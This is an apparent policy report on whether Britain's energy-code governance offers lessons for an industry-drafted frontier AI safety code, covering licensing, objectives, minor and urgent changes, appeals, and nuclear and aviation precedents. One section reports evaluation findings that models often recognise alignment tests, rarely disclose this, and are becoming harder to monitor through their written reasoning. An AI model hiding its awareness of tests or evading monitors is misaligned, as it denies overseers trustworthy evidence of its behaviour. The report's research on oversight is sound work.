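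## Is frontier AI enough like energy for the lessons to carry over?

A brief search in early December 2026 found no published work that applies the governance of Britain's energy codes to AI. The nearest comparison is with aviation and nuclear power, where industry consortia helped improve safety. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from those industries and argues that similar bodies could use AI companies' expertise and resources. An essay in the magazine Resources draws on energy and climate policy, but its lessons concern catastrophic risk, local communities and lost jobs. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) covers energy companies' own use of AI.

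Frontier AI is more like aviation and nuclear power than gas and electricity markets in the harm a failure could cause. But the energy codes are useful because they provide a thirty-year record of firms drafting binding rules for a regulator to approve. How much of that record applies to AI depends on which features of the energy industry caused the codes' problems.

### What outsiders can check

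AI companies know more about their products than any regulator does, just as energy firms knew more about theirs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for regulating advanced models, said that regulators often draw on private expertise, but that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough.

A review by the non-profit evaluator METR shows how wide the gap is. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too loosely worded to prove much, and had counted one missing answer as a negative.

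Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered a different danger in October, that a model might act against its developer's intentions when the stakes are high. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

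METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them.

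Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety.

The private evidence mattered because the judgement was close. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they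 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which nobody could have worked out from the public version.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This creates a serious problem for an AI safety code, because a workgroup of AI developers would need to discuss facts that its members are trying hardest to keep from one another. An energy workgroup can function because suppliers will discuss their costs and computer systems in front of competitors, even if they slant the figures in their own favour.

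METR was also in a weaker position than Ofgem, which can demand information from licence holders, whereas Anthropic could refuse METR's requests. Bot Mutiny reports METR's concern that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. In both industries, few people outside the firms have the necessary knowledge, and the firms want to hire them. The lesson about informational capture therefore probably applies more strongly to AI than to energy.

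### Rules that go out of date

The UK government's *Energy code reform government response* says the codes succeeded when the energy system was more predictable and changed gradually, but that their governance no longer suits a system that is changing rapidly. AI is changing much faster. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The energy code change P272 took nearly six years, and an AI safety rule that took a third as long could arrive after developers had replaced the models it was written for.

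This strengthens the lesson about delay, but it also raises the question of whether AI needs detailed rules of the same kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends asking developers for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argues that this suits an industry that is changing quickly and is poorly understood, and that regulators could write precise rules later, once good practice for models of a given capability is clear. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers how specific the requirements for each of nine safety practices should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards.

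The energy industry had less choice about how detailed its rules were, because a rule that divides a bill between two suppliers has to be exact. An AI safety code would not divide bills, so it could be much shorter than the Balancing and Settlement Code, and the criticism that the energy codes are too complex applies less to AI. But a general requirement leaves more to the judgement of the official who applies it, and METR's reviews show how hard that judgement is even for specialists with unusual access.

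### A market that works without common rules

An electricity supplier cannot do business until everyone agrees how to measure and charge for what flows through shared wires. The firms all needed a working code, however much they disagreed about a modification. AI companies can train and sell models without any such agreement.

This difference weakens the most reassuring part of the energy record, that firms kept the process going for decades. A supplier that delayed a modification was still bound by the old rule. Delaying the first AI safety code would leave companies with no common rule, and some of them would prefer that. Project Nexus took about eight years even though the industry wanted it.

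AI companies do have one reason to want a common code, since it would keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones. But it can only do this if it binds every serious competitor. If a leading developer stayed outside it, the others would have the same reason to loosen their rules that Anthropic gave for loosening its own.

### Meters and tests

Energy firms can settle many disputes by reading a meter. The readings have flaws, as the argument over scaling factors in P507 showed, but a later reading usually corrects an earlier estimate. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no comparable check, short of an accident. If a model fails to help with a biological weapon in a test, it may be unable to help, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back.

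Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found signs that results like these are becoming harder to interpret. Developers often monitor one AI model by having another read its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In 96% of cases in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties are weakening faster than they anticipated.

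A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that there is little evidence on this. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to the post, the company published little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

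Models also rarely say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that the problem undermines the evidence from evaluations and will be harder to detect in more capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

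This makes a code harder to draft and enforce. Uncertain cost estimates helped turn the panel against P272. A company opposed to an AI safety rule could point to much deeper uncertainty, and it would often be right. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A developer could also follow a testing rule exactly and still release a dangerous model, whereas a supplier's misstated volumes will usually conflict with meter readings.

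### A dozen companies, and everyone else

The main energy codes bind hundreds of firms, whereas a frontier AI code might bind about a dozen, judging by the 16 companies that made the Seoul promises and the 26 early signatories of the EU Code. Each could have its own seat without elections, and all of them could afford to attend. *Safety cases for frontier AI* similarly suggests that a handful of well-resourced developers could bear the cost of compliance. The harm to small firms is therefore a weaker objection to an AI safety code, unless the government later extended the code to smaller developers.

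Concentration would be worse on an AI panel, however. The six largest energy firms employed under a quarter of panel members in 2015, but the largest AI developers would make up nearly the whole industry side. Their interests would sometimes differ, as the big energy firms' did, because some let the public download their models and others don't. But when they agreed, there would be few smaller companies or network owners to oppose them.

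The subject of the disputes matters even more. Most energy disputes move money between code parties. When Drax asked to backdate the scaling factors, the suppliers who would have paid had both the knowledge and the motive to object. A weak AI safety test would save every developer money at no cost to anyone on the panel, and if it missed a danger, the victims might be people with no connection to the industry. Rivalry slowed energy reforms, but it also exposed self-serving proposals, which it would do less reliably in AI. Companies could probably agree quickly to loosen a test that was expensive for all of them.

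Some energy rules do protect outsiders. The Grid Code, which the network companies have long drafted, helps to prevent blackouts, but a blackout also harms the firms immediately. Gas emergencies are a closer parallel to frontier AI because the firms did not agree on how much to spend on preventing them, and Britain did not rely on the industry to draft the gas emergency rules.

A disaster at one AI company would also hurt its competitors, since governments might restrict them all. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, because another accident could have threatened every plant. But most of those operators were local monopolies that could share safety lessons without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete with each other for customers.

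### Licences and borders

Supplying electricity in Great Britain without a licence or an exemption is an offence. Ofgem can withdraw a supplier's licence, and another supplier then takes over the customers, who keep the same wires and meters. No country has a comparable general licence for developing frontier AI. The EU and the US can force a model off the market, but unless a statute made joining a condition of doing business, an AI safety code would be as optional as the EU Code.

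Location makes enforcement harder for AI than for energy. EDF is French and RWE is German, but their British power stations and customers are in Britain, where Ofgem can reach them. An AI company can serve British users from computers abroad, and if it has published a model for download, it cannot take back the copies. It could also respond to a strict British rule by releasing the model everywhere else. Britain might then lose a useful product without being protected, since someone abroad could use the model to attack British targets.

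Energy offers only limited help with regulating AI across borders. The codes have had to incorporate rules made abroad, and Xoserve warned that European requirements added to the risks of Project Nexus. That experience suggests whoever runs a national AI code would need time and staff to keep up with foreign rules, but it doesn't show how to bind a company with no assets in the country.

### Rivals in one room

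Competition law in Britain, the EU and the United States restricts agreements between competitors. Developers who agreed on a method for detecting a dangerous capability would probably be legally safe, provided any company could use the method and nobody used it to exclude a rival. An agreement to delay releases or train models more slowly would be much riskier, because it would limit what customers could buy. This is now a practical question. Cotra describes a debate about having outside evaluators verify "pacing commitments", which are promises to slow AI development.

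Energy firms can answer such a complaint by pointing out that their licences oblige them to join the codes. Britain's Competition Act 1998 bans anti-competitive agreements, except to the extent that firms make them to comply with a legal requirement. A statutory AI safety code could have the same protection, while a voluntary one might not. The protection would not apply abroad, so companies that agreed in Britain to hold back a model could still face a case in the United States or the European Union.

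Two American cases show the antitrust risk in letting an industry help write its own rules. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code, which many states routinely adopted as law. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust protection for lobbying government did not cover them. In a 2015 case about a North Carolina dental board run mostly by practising dentists, the Court held that a state body controlled by people active in the market is exempt from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. If California ever gave AI companies a similar role in writing its safety rules, state officials would have to examine the substance of each rule, or the companies could face antitrust claims for having agreed to it.

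## Which features of the energy codes would help or hinder an AI safety code?

The legal duty that protects energy firms from competition complaints is also the feature of the codes most worth copying, because it would remove the choice AI companies had over whether to sign the EU Code. Some of the other features would work in an AI safety code if they were redesigned, and a few would probably do more harm than good. Nobody has run such a code, so all these judgements are inferred from energy, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

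### A duty to join and a right to propose

Companies could be required to hold a licence before releasing a frontier model, and the licence would oblige them to obey the code, including any later changes. This would remove the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its policy in February, that careful developers lose ground when their competitors make no such promises.

The main objection to a licence is that it lets officials decide who may offer AI, and that the cost of getting one protects the companies that already have it. A regulator could avoid much of this by granting the licence automatically to any company that signed the code, and by requiring it only for models above a set level of capability. The energy record strongly supports the licence duty, because the existing rules bound firms throughout their longest disputes, but it offers little guidance on companies that have no assets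 in the country.

The energy codes' wide right to propose changes is also worth keeping. It took a small supplier, SmartestEnergy, to propose P272, the change to half-hourly settlement. In AI, the people most likely to notice a weak test include outside evaluators, university researchers and government testers, none of whom would be parties to the code. If only developers could propose changes, a useless test that was cheap for all of them to run might stay in the code indefinitely.

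Opening the process could bring many poor proposals, or some designed to burden a single competitor. Britain's new system deals with this through an initial check and a right of appeal, and an AI safety code could do the same. But it would need a different rule for abandoned proposals. Under the rules that Ofgem and the energy ministry settled in March, a proposer who wants to give up a proposal can ask the code manager or another code party to adopt it. If neither will, the code manager can withdraw it. An AI safety proposal could be lost this way if a small research group ran out of money or its author took a job with a developer. A public testing body should have the chance to adopt the proposal before it is withdrawn.

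The energy evidence for this feature is only moderate, because small firms seldom used their right to propose changes. To address this, the new licence requires code managers to act as a "critical friend" to participants with fewer resources. University researchers would need the same help with an AI safety code.

### Reports, alternatives and reasons

A published report on each change would let outsiders check the argument before the rule took effect. It would also give the regulator a choice, as the second version of P507 gave Ofgem.

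The strongest argument against publication is that a good report on an AI test might help attackers defeat safeguards or competitors catch up. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows that the second worry arises in practice. The code could require a full version for the regulator and for outside evaluators bound by confidentiality, and a public version that lists what was removed and why.

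The range of alternatives matters as much as the reasons. Companies that all dislike an expensive test have no motive to draft a stricter one, so every report should include at least one option stricter than the existing rule. Ofgem's new tests for alternatives would not guarantee this, because they only screen options that somebody proposes.

Code managers will have to record the views of the advisory forum, explain any disagreement with it, and assess how each change would affect consumers. Some respondents doubted that the consumer assessments would be worth the work, and asked how a code manager should weigh short-term effects against long-term ones. The government and Ofgem kept the requirement but let code managers decide how much detail each case needs. An AI safety code should require a similar assessment of how each change would affect people outside the industry, with a minimum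 level of detail so that a drafter could not dismiss the risk in a sentence.

P507 is good evidence for allowing alternatives. The evidence for requiring published reasons is weaker, because panels often gave very sparse ones and a duty to publish doesn't make the reasoning better.

### Should safety be a written objective?

An AI safety code needs to name safety explicitly among its objectives. British code panels give little weight to aims missing from the objectives, as the wind farm connections of the 2000s showed. If AI companies drafted a code whose objectives were consistent testing, fair competition and low administrative costs, a proposal to drop half the tests of whether models help with biological weapons would do well on costs, and nobody would have to explain how it affected the risk.

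But simply adding safety to the list would not be enough. Under Ofgem's *Authority Guidance on Code Modification Prioritisation* (2026), panels are expected to assess a proposal's complexity, its importance and its fit with Ofgem's strategy, give the three equal weight, and reach a balanced judgement. That is a sensible way to decide which proposals to consider first, but applied to safety it would let a large saving outweigh a small increase in the chance of a disaster, with the companies estimating both.

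A two-step test would be better. The first step would be to check whether the change made serious harm to people outside the industry more likely than under the existing rule. If it did, the change would fail, however much it saved. Only changes that passed would then be judged on cost and competition.

Changes are hardest to judge when nobody can estimate their effect on safety, which might be true of most changes to an AI code. If uncertainty always counted against a change, the code could never replace a poor test with a better but unfamiliar one. The regulator could instead require developers to run the old and new tests side by side for a time and compare the results. That would cost money, but far less than keeping a bad test for years.

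Companies could also misuse a safety objective. Developers that sell access to their models might propose, on safety grounds, a ban on publishing models for download, which would remove some of their competitors. Such a ban might be justified for the most dangerous models. To make these safety claims easier to check, the objective should name the harms it covers, such as mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Vague wording would let companies decide what the objective means. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, finds that providers keep significant discretion over how they interpret their duties even with standards and a code of practice.

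The people who draft the code must also be unable to change its objectives. Britain put its codes' objectives in licence conditions, which Ofgem controls. Ofgem's *Electricity System Operator licence* (2023) has a separate condition for each of the main electricity codes its holder was responsible for. An AI regulator should keep the safety objective in the licence or the statute. It should also judge changes by the same objectives as the panel, which would avoid complaints like RWE's about P229.

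The history of the energy codes gives moderate support for a written objective. It shows what happens to aims left off the list of objectives, but it includes few disputes in which firms wanted to save money at the expense of safety. The closest example is gas emergencies, where Parliament let Ofgem itself rewrite the code.

### Who decides that an AI change is minor?

An AI safety code must have a quick route for changes, because tests for AI models go out of date within months and a regulator with few specialists can't spend weeks on each corrected reference. The danger is that whoever classifies a change as minor can remove it from the regulator's view.

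In energy, the panel makes the first decision, as the Joint Office of Gas Transporters explains for the gas code, and a proposer who wants Ofgem to decide has to justify it. The Joint Office's 2023 guidance suggests that Ofgem will probably need to decide if a change slows supplier switching, reduces competition or materially raises costs that reach consumers. A similar list for electricity from National Grid ESO, which ran the transmission system before NESO, includes material effects on system security. The Joint Office's *UNC Modification Proposal Guidelines Document* (2026) requires fast-track proposers to supply finished legal text.

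People can usually estimate whether a change to an energy code will slow down switching suppliers or raise bills. Judging whether a small edit to an AI test matters is much harder. Suppose a code required testers to spend 200 hours trying to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and the companies proposed cutting this to 100. The edit would treat all developers alike, save them money and leave competition unchanged, so it would look minor on most of the energy criteria. But it could decide whether the testers found anything. Anthropic has itself made edits of this size, such as lengthening the interval between tests and widening the exemption for insiders, each with a plausible explanation.

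An AI safety code should instead treat a change as material unless its proposer shows that it isn't. The regulator, not the panel, should decide. Companies could send the regulator a notice with the finished text of a change they considered minor, and it would take effect after, say, ten working days unless the regulator objected. Any change that raised a threshold, reduced testing or added an exemption would go through the ordinary process, however small. Companies could adopt stricter tests at once. The regulator should also review all the minor changes together once a year, because small changes can add up to a large one.

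It isn't always clear whether a change would tighten or relax the rules. Anthropic argued that less frequent testing would be more thorough, and it may have been right. A change that does both would have to take the slower route, which would delay some good changes. Companies might also resist strict rules if they knew how hard it would be to relax them later. That is the best reason to let the regulator approve a relaxation quickly when outside evaluators support it.

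The regulator's workload should be manageable. If an AI safety code produced 100 changes a year and 30 of them were minor, roughly the share in the energy codes in 2015, the regulator would receive notice of a minor change about every eight working days. Companies would also lose little speed, since the self-governance route was not significantly faster in energy.

The energy record shows only that the route is workable. The CMA reported no case of a panel passing an important change as minor. The main argument for a stricter version is that the effect of an AI test is much harder to judge.

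### Urgent changes

Britain's energy codes differ on who decides whether a proposed change is urgent. Ofgem's *Code modification urgency criteria* lists seven codes for which Ofgem decides. The panel decides for the Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement, the code manager makes the first decision for the Retail Energy Code, and the Distribution Code has no specific rules on urgency.

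Commercial impact is one accepted ground for treating a change as urgent, as in P507. Under an AI safety code, a company could use that ground to seek urgent relief from a test that was delaying a profitable release. Commercial loss should therefore not count, and the urgent route should be open only to changes that make the rules stricter. The regulator could impose a temporary rule within a day, for example after someone found a simple way to defeat a common safeguard. The rule would lapse after six months unless it passed through the ordinary process.

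A rushed rule could be wrong and could interrupt a service that hospitals or banks rely on. The expiry date limits that damage but doesn't prevent it. Still, P507 showed how slow the existing urgent route can be.

Speed also depends on somebody reporting the problem. Cybersecurity Dive describes a draft proposal by an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations for sharing reports of AI security incidents, with deadlines such as 72 hours for notifying customers. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry's association, says work on such channels is at an early stage. An AI safety code should require companies to tell the regulator as well as their customers, since customers cannot change the rules.

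The energy codes' record is weak evidence that code changes can deal with urgent AI risks. When the grid is in immediate danger, the system operator instructs power stations directly and doesn't wait for a code change. An AI regulator would need a separate power to restrict a dangerous model, like the one the EU's AI Office has, because even a fast code change affects only future conduct.

### When no company proposes anything

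The most dangerous feature to copy would be Ofgem's old power to veto rule changes but not write them. A regulator with only a veto cannot fix a weak rule that companies leave alone, and it can do nothing before the first rule exists. Energy firms could not trade without a code, but AI companies can, so they would lose nothing by not proposing one.

There are serious reasons to keep the regulator out of drafting. Officials may get a test wrong if they write it without fully understanding it, and would then struggle to judge it impartially. Companies could also blame the regulator's text if something went wrong.

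The regulator could require an outcome without designing the test for it. For example, it could require developers to show that a model can't give substantial help with a biological weapon, and leave the companies to propose a method. No model within the rule's scope could be released until the regulator approved a method, so the companies would have a strong reason to propose one quickly.

That default could do harm. If nobody knew how to test for a particular danger, the rule would stop releases until researchers developed a test. A regulator should apply it to one named capability at a time, consult first, and publish its reasons. It should also have two milder tools to try first. It could order the companies to propose a change by a fixed date, as Ofgem can after a Significant Code Review, and it could write a temporary rule itself if they missed the deadline.

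Ofgem's new powers to change the codes directly are a useful model for an AI safety code. While Ofgem is making such a change, nobody can propose a modification on the same subject without its consent, proposals already under way normally pause, and Ofgem can order the code manager to help. This stops firms from using a rival proposal to confuse the issue. But in AI, the freeze should apply only to proposals that would loosen the rules. Otherwise, a slow official project could hold up a stricter test that an outside evaluator had already designed.

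The regulator also has to know when to act. To avoid knowledge gaps like Ofgem's, an AI regulator should review every rule on a fixed cycle, and start an early review after a serious incident or when an evaluator finds that a test missed something.

The energy codes offer strong evidence for giving a regulator the power to write code changes itself, since the CMA had to impose locational charging for transmission losses and the government had to impose the new approach to wind farm connections. But the half-hourly settlement reform showed that a regulator with this power isn't necessarily quick.

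### Who controls the timetable?

Ofgem's 2026 priority rules still leave much of the timing to the panels. A panel gives each proposal standard or high priority and publishes its reasons. It can pause a standard proposal that depends on another one, or delay a complex change until people have time to work on it. It must review its decisions twice a year, and Ofgem expects it to review them again after a new strategy statement or government policy.

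Companies should have some say in the timing, because they know how long it takes to build and check a new test. An official deadline that ignored this would produce a bad test. But a company that expects to lose from a rule gains financially from delaying it, and after a year's delay the AI models the rule was written for could be out of use. The argument about staff time is weaker for large AI companies than it was for small energy suppliers.

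In a better design, the regulator would set the date for a decision, and the companies would plan the steps before it. If the companies missed the date, the regulator could decide on the evidence it had or use its own text. In the transmission losses case, by contrast, the regulator lost its power to decide after a missed deadline.

The new code manager licences go some way towards this. When Ofgem sends back an inadequate report, it will be able to set a timetable for resubmission that the code manager must follow. The energy record strongly supports removing the industry's control over the end date. Delays may still occur, since Project Nexus missed more than one date after everyone had agreed on the change.

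### Seats, money and staff

The best argument for letting companies draft the rules comes from technical standards. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) argues that voluntary standards, written by consensus in an open process with many kinds of participant, are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI. It cites the success of such standards for earlier digital technologies.

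This supports open workgroups more than panel seats, because a panel that code parties elect is not an open process in their sense. Standards also fail in different ways. If two devices follow a faulty communication standard, they don't connect and everyone notices, whereas a faulty test for a dangerous ability will usually produce a reassuring result.

AI companies should therefore take part in workgroups, where their knowledge is most useful, and advise on the result, but they shouldn't hold the votes that decide the recommendation. Each workgroup should also include people from a public testing body who can run the proposed test on real models. Including these testers would probably matter more than denying companies the deciding votes, because the energy record points more to informational capture than to control of the panels. For the same reason, the record only moderately supports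 denying companies those votes.

Industry funding is easier to defend, because the developers create the risk and can afford the bill. The usual objection is that an administrator will be reluctant to upset the companies that pay it, but this depends on how they pay. Companies have much less influence over the administrator if they pay a compulsory levy, set by the regulator for several years at a time, than if they pay a subscription they can withdraw. For the same reason, the companies should not be able to remove the administrator's directors, as code parties can at Elexon and RECCo.

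The administrator would also own things that a replacement would need. The code manager licence, written by Ofgem and the energy ministry, addresses this by requiring a code manager to review its handover plan at least every five years and, when it leaves, to hand over the intellectual property that its successor needs. An AI safety code would need a handover rule that covers the test questions, the software that marks the answers and the records of past results. If the administrator could keep those, the regulator could threaten to replace it but would be very reluctant to do so.

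Energy provides little evidence of money or borrowed staff distorting decisions, so the case for a levy rests on caution.

### Appeals

A regulator that can veto code changes, write its own and control the timetable needs an outside check, and an appeal on the merits is the obvious one. Appeals would also make the regulator's stronger powers easier for companies to accept. But a developer with billions of pounds could use them to keep a costly test from taking effect until it no longer mattered.

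An AI safety rule should apply while it is under appeal, unless the appeal body finds strong reason to suspend it. The body should include members who understand AI testing, since Britain's technical energy codes have no such appeal partly because the Competition and Markets Authority lacks the expertise.

Two of the British limits on appeals would be harmful in AI. First, only materially affected parties and their representatives can appeal. A developer could easily show that a strict rule affected it. Someone who might die in an attack that a weak test failed to prevent would find that much harder, so a public body should have the right to appeal on the ground that a rule is too weak. Second, no one can appeal a decision in which Ofgem agreed with the code manager. In a small industry whose members all wanted a looser test, that would prevent an appeal when the public most needed one.

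Evidence from the energy codes is limited, but financial risk deterred four suppliers from challenging Ofgem over imbalance charges. This suggests that appeals mainly serve parties that can afford to lose, which supports giving a publicly funded body the right to appeal.

### Nuclear power: a voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

Nuclear power offers the most encouraging precedent for industry-led safety rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident, inspects its members' plants. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

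INPO differs from an energy panel in ways that support several of the verdicts on AI. A presentation published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, explains that nuclear companies help to develop INPO's standards but INPO decides on them. The companies also lend experts to its inspection teams. INPO's mission is safety and reliability, and its then president, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, said that it could not legally act as an advocate for the industry. The companies fund INPO directly, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* treats its success as a surprise for that reason. That success shows that industry money doesn't have to ruin a safety body.

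INPO membership is voluntary, but plant owners are under strong pressure to join, so its example may not count against a licence duty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of whether insurers could regulate frontier AI, describes that pressure. Owners must be members to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and the NRC can revoke a plant's licence. INPO once brought about the removal of two top executives at a utility by passing damaging information to the NRC. The study cites an argument that the constant threat of more regulation keeps the scheme working. It finds that the Frontier Model Forum has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

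The newest nuclear companies show that firms may not volunteer without that pressure. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join or planned to join later, and several have not yet built anything. Still, these technology start-ups resemble AI developers more closely than the old utilities do.

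INPO also has advantages that AI lacks. Each emergency shutdown avoided saves a plant owner about $10 million, by an INPO executive's estimate, so safer operation often pays for itself. A stricter AI test mostly adds expense and delay. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which may make operators more candid. An AI safety code could also keep inspections of individual companies confidential, but not the reasons for changing a rule that binds everyone.

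Lochbaum (2008) argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that INPO "has failed repeatedly", citing plants including Millstone in Connecticut and Salem in New Jersey. He also blames the NRC. These cases weaken any claim that peer pressure alone is enough, although the United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO was created.

### Aviation: who certifies the maker's work?

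Evidence from aviation supports the warnings about seats and minor changes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees certify some of their own company's work on its behalf. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported "undue pressure" from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

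Those Boeing employees had a formal duty to represent the public regulator, much as some energy panel members must act for the code as a whole, but Boeing still paid their salaries and managed their careers. A promise of impartiality is therefore weak protection in an AI workgroup unless the regulator also protects the people who keep it. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection.

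The crashes also bear on the question of who decides which changes are minor. Boeing made the software behind them more powerful during development, and FAA officials did not fully understand the change. The regulator had judged one version while the company built another. This is a better warning for AI than anything in the energy record, because the error led to deaths rather than financial losses.

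The crashes are compatible with the finding by Simpson and colleagues that industry consortia have made aviation safer, because companies can share information about hazards without deciding for themselves whether a product is safe enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that governments struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists, which is a good reason to use private experts under public supervision. Simpson and colleagues also see a role for the state, and address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators.

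### The verdicts

| Feature of the energy codes | Verdict for an AI safety code | Main change in design | Support from the energy record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to comply through a licence | Helps | Automatic licence for any company that signs, above a capability threshold | Strong |
| Wide rights to propose changes | Helps | Include evaluators and researchers; a public body can adopt abandoned proposals | Moderate |
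| Published reports with alternatives and reasons | Helps | A full version for the regulator, and always one stricter option | Good for alternatives, weaker for reasons |
| Written objectives | Helps if safety comes first | Safety as a test that every change must pass before anyone weighs costs | Moderate |
| Quick track for minor changes | Helps only if the regulator classifies changes | Presume that a change is material; loosening never counts as minor | Weak; aviation gives a clearer warning |
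| Urgent track | Helps if it only tightens rules | Temporary rules with an expiry date; commercial loss is not a ground | Weak |
| Regulator's veto without power to write | Hinders | Power to order a proposal, write a rule or hold back a release | Strong |
| Industry control of timetables | Hinders | Regulator sets the end date and can decide if companies miss it | Strong |
| Panel seats for the regulated | Hinders if the seats carry deciding votes | Companies draft and advise, alongside public testers | Moderate; nuclear power agrees |
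| Funding and administration by industry | Acceptable with safeguards | Compulsory levy, protected directors, handover of test materials | Weak; INPO shows it can work |
| Appeals | Helps if open to the public side | Rule applies during the appeal; a public body can challenge weak rules | Thin |

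## How would one disputed AI safety rule fare under four designs?

Suppose twelve companies have joined an AI safety code that requires each of them to check, before releasing a new model, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A university research group finds a gap in the code and wants an extra test. A company would retrain a copy of the model until it stopped refusing dangerous requests, then have biologists try to get useful help from it.

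The example and its figures are fictional. At each major release, the test would cost ten of the companies about £1 million each and take about a week. The other two let anyone download their models, so they would have to repeat the test on many modified copies, which would cost each company £15 million and take two months. Those two companies would therefore pay £30 million of the £40 million total.

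The group has a strong case, since people who download a model can remove its refusals themselves. The two companies also have a fair complaint, because the rule would hold back their releases but barely affect ten competitors.

The time estimates below run from the formal proposal to the day the companies must comply. They come from recorded cases in British energy and American finance, so they are rough guides to an AI dispute.

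### An industry panel with a regulator's veto

Under Britain's 2015 arrangements, the research group could propose the test itself only if the code allowed outsiders to make proposals. Otherwise, it would need one of the ten companies to sponsor the proposal. One might agree, if only because the test would slow down two competitors.

The two companies would have their best chance in the workgroup. If their cost estimates ran from £10 million to £60 million each, the panel could cite the spread as a reason to wait, as the P272 panel did. They could also draft a milder alternative, such as testing a single modified copy, and hope the regulator preferred it. They would lose a vote by ten to two, and if the regulator agreed with the majority, they could not appeal to the CMA. The regulator could reject the test or send the report back, but it could not write a stronger version.

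The 17-day switching rules, which cost suppliers little, became binding about 12 months after the first code proposals. P272 spent 19 months with the panel and 22 with Ofgem, and firms then had about 18 months to prepare, for a total of about 59 months to the planned start.

### A licensed code manager

An independent code manager would assess the group's proposal against set criteria, and the group could appeal to the regulator if the manager refused it. The regulator could also name biological misuse as a priority in its annual strategy, and the manager would then have to plan for it. The test would no longer need a company to sponsor it.

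The two companies would keep their influence over the cost figures, but it might not help them much here. A public testing body could download their models, run the test itself and see how long it took. No outsider could have done that with a supplier's computer systems in P272.

The code manager could still weaken the test by recommending the milder version, perhaps to avoid a long dispute. If the regulator agreed, the research group could not appeal on the merits under Britain's new rules, because the decision would not materially affect the group's interests and the regulator had followed the recommendation.

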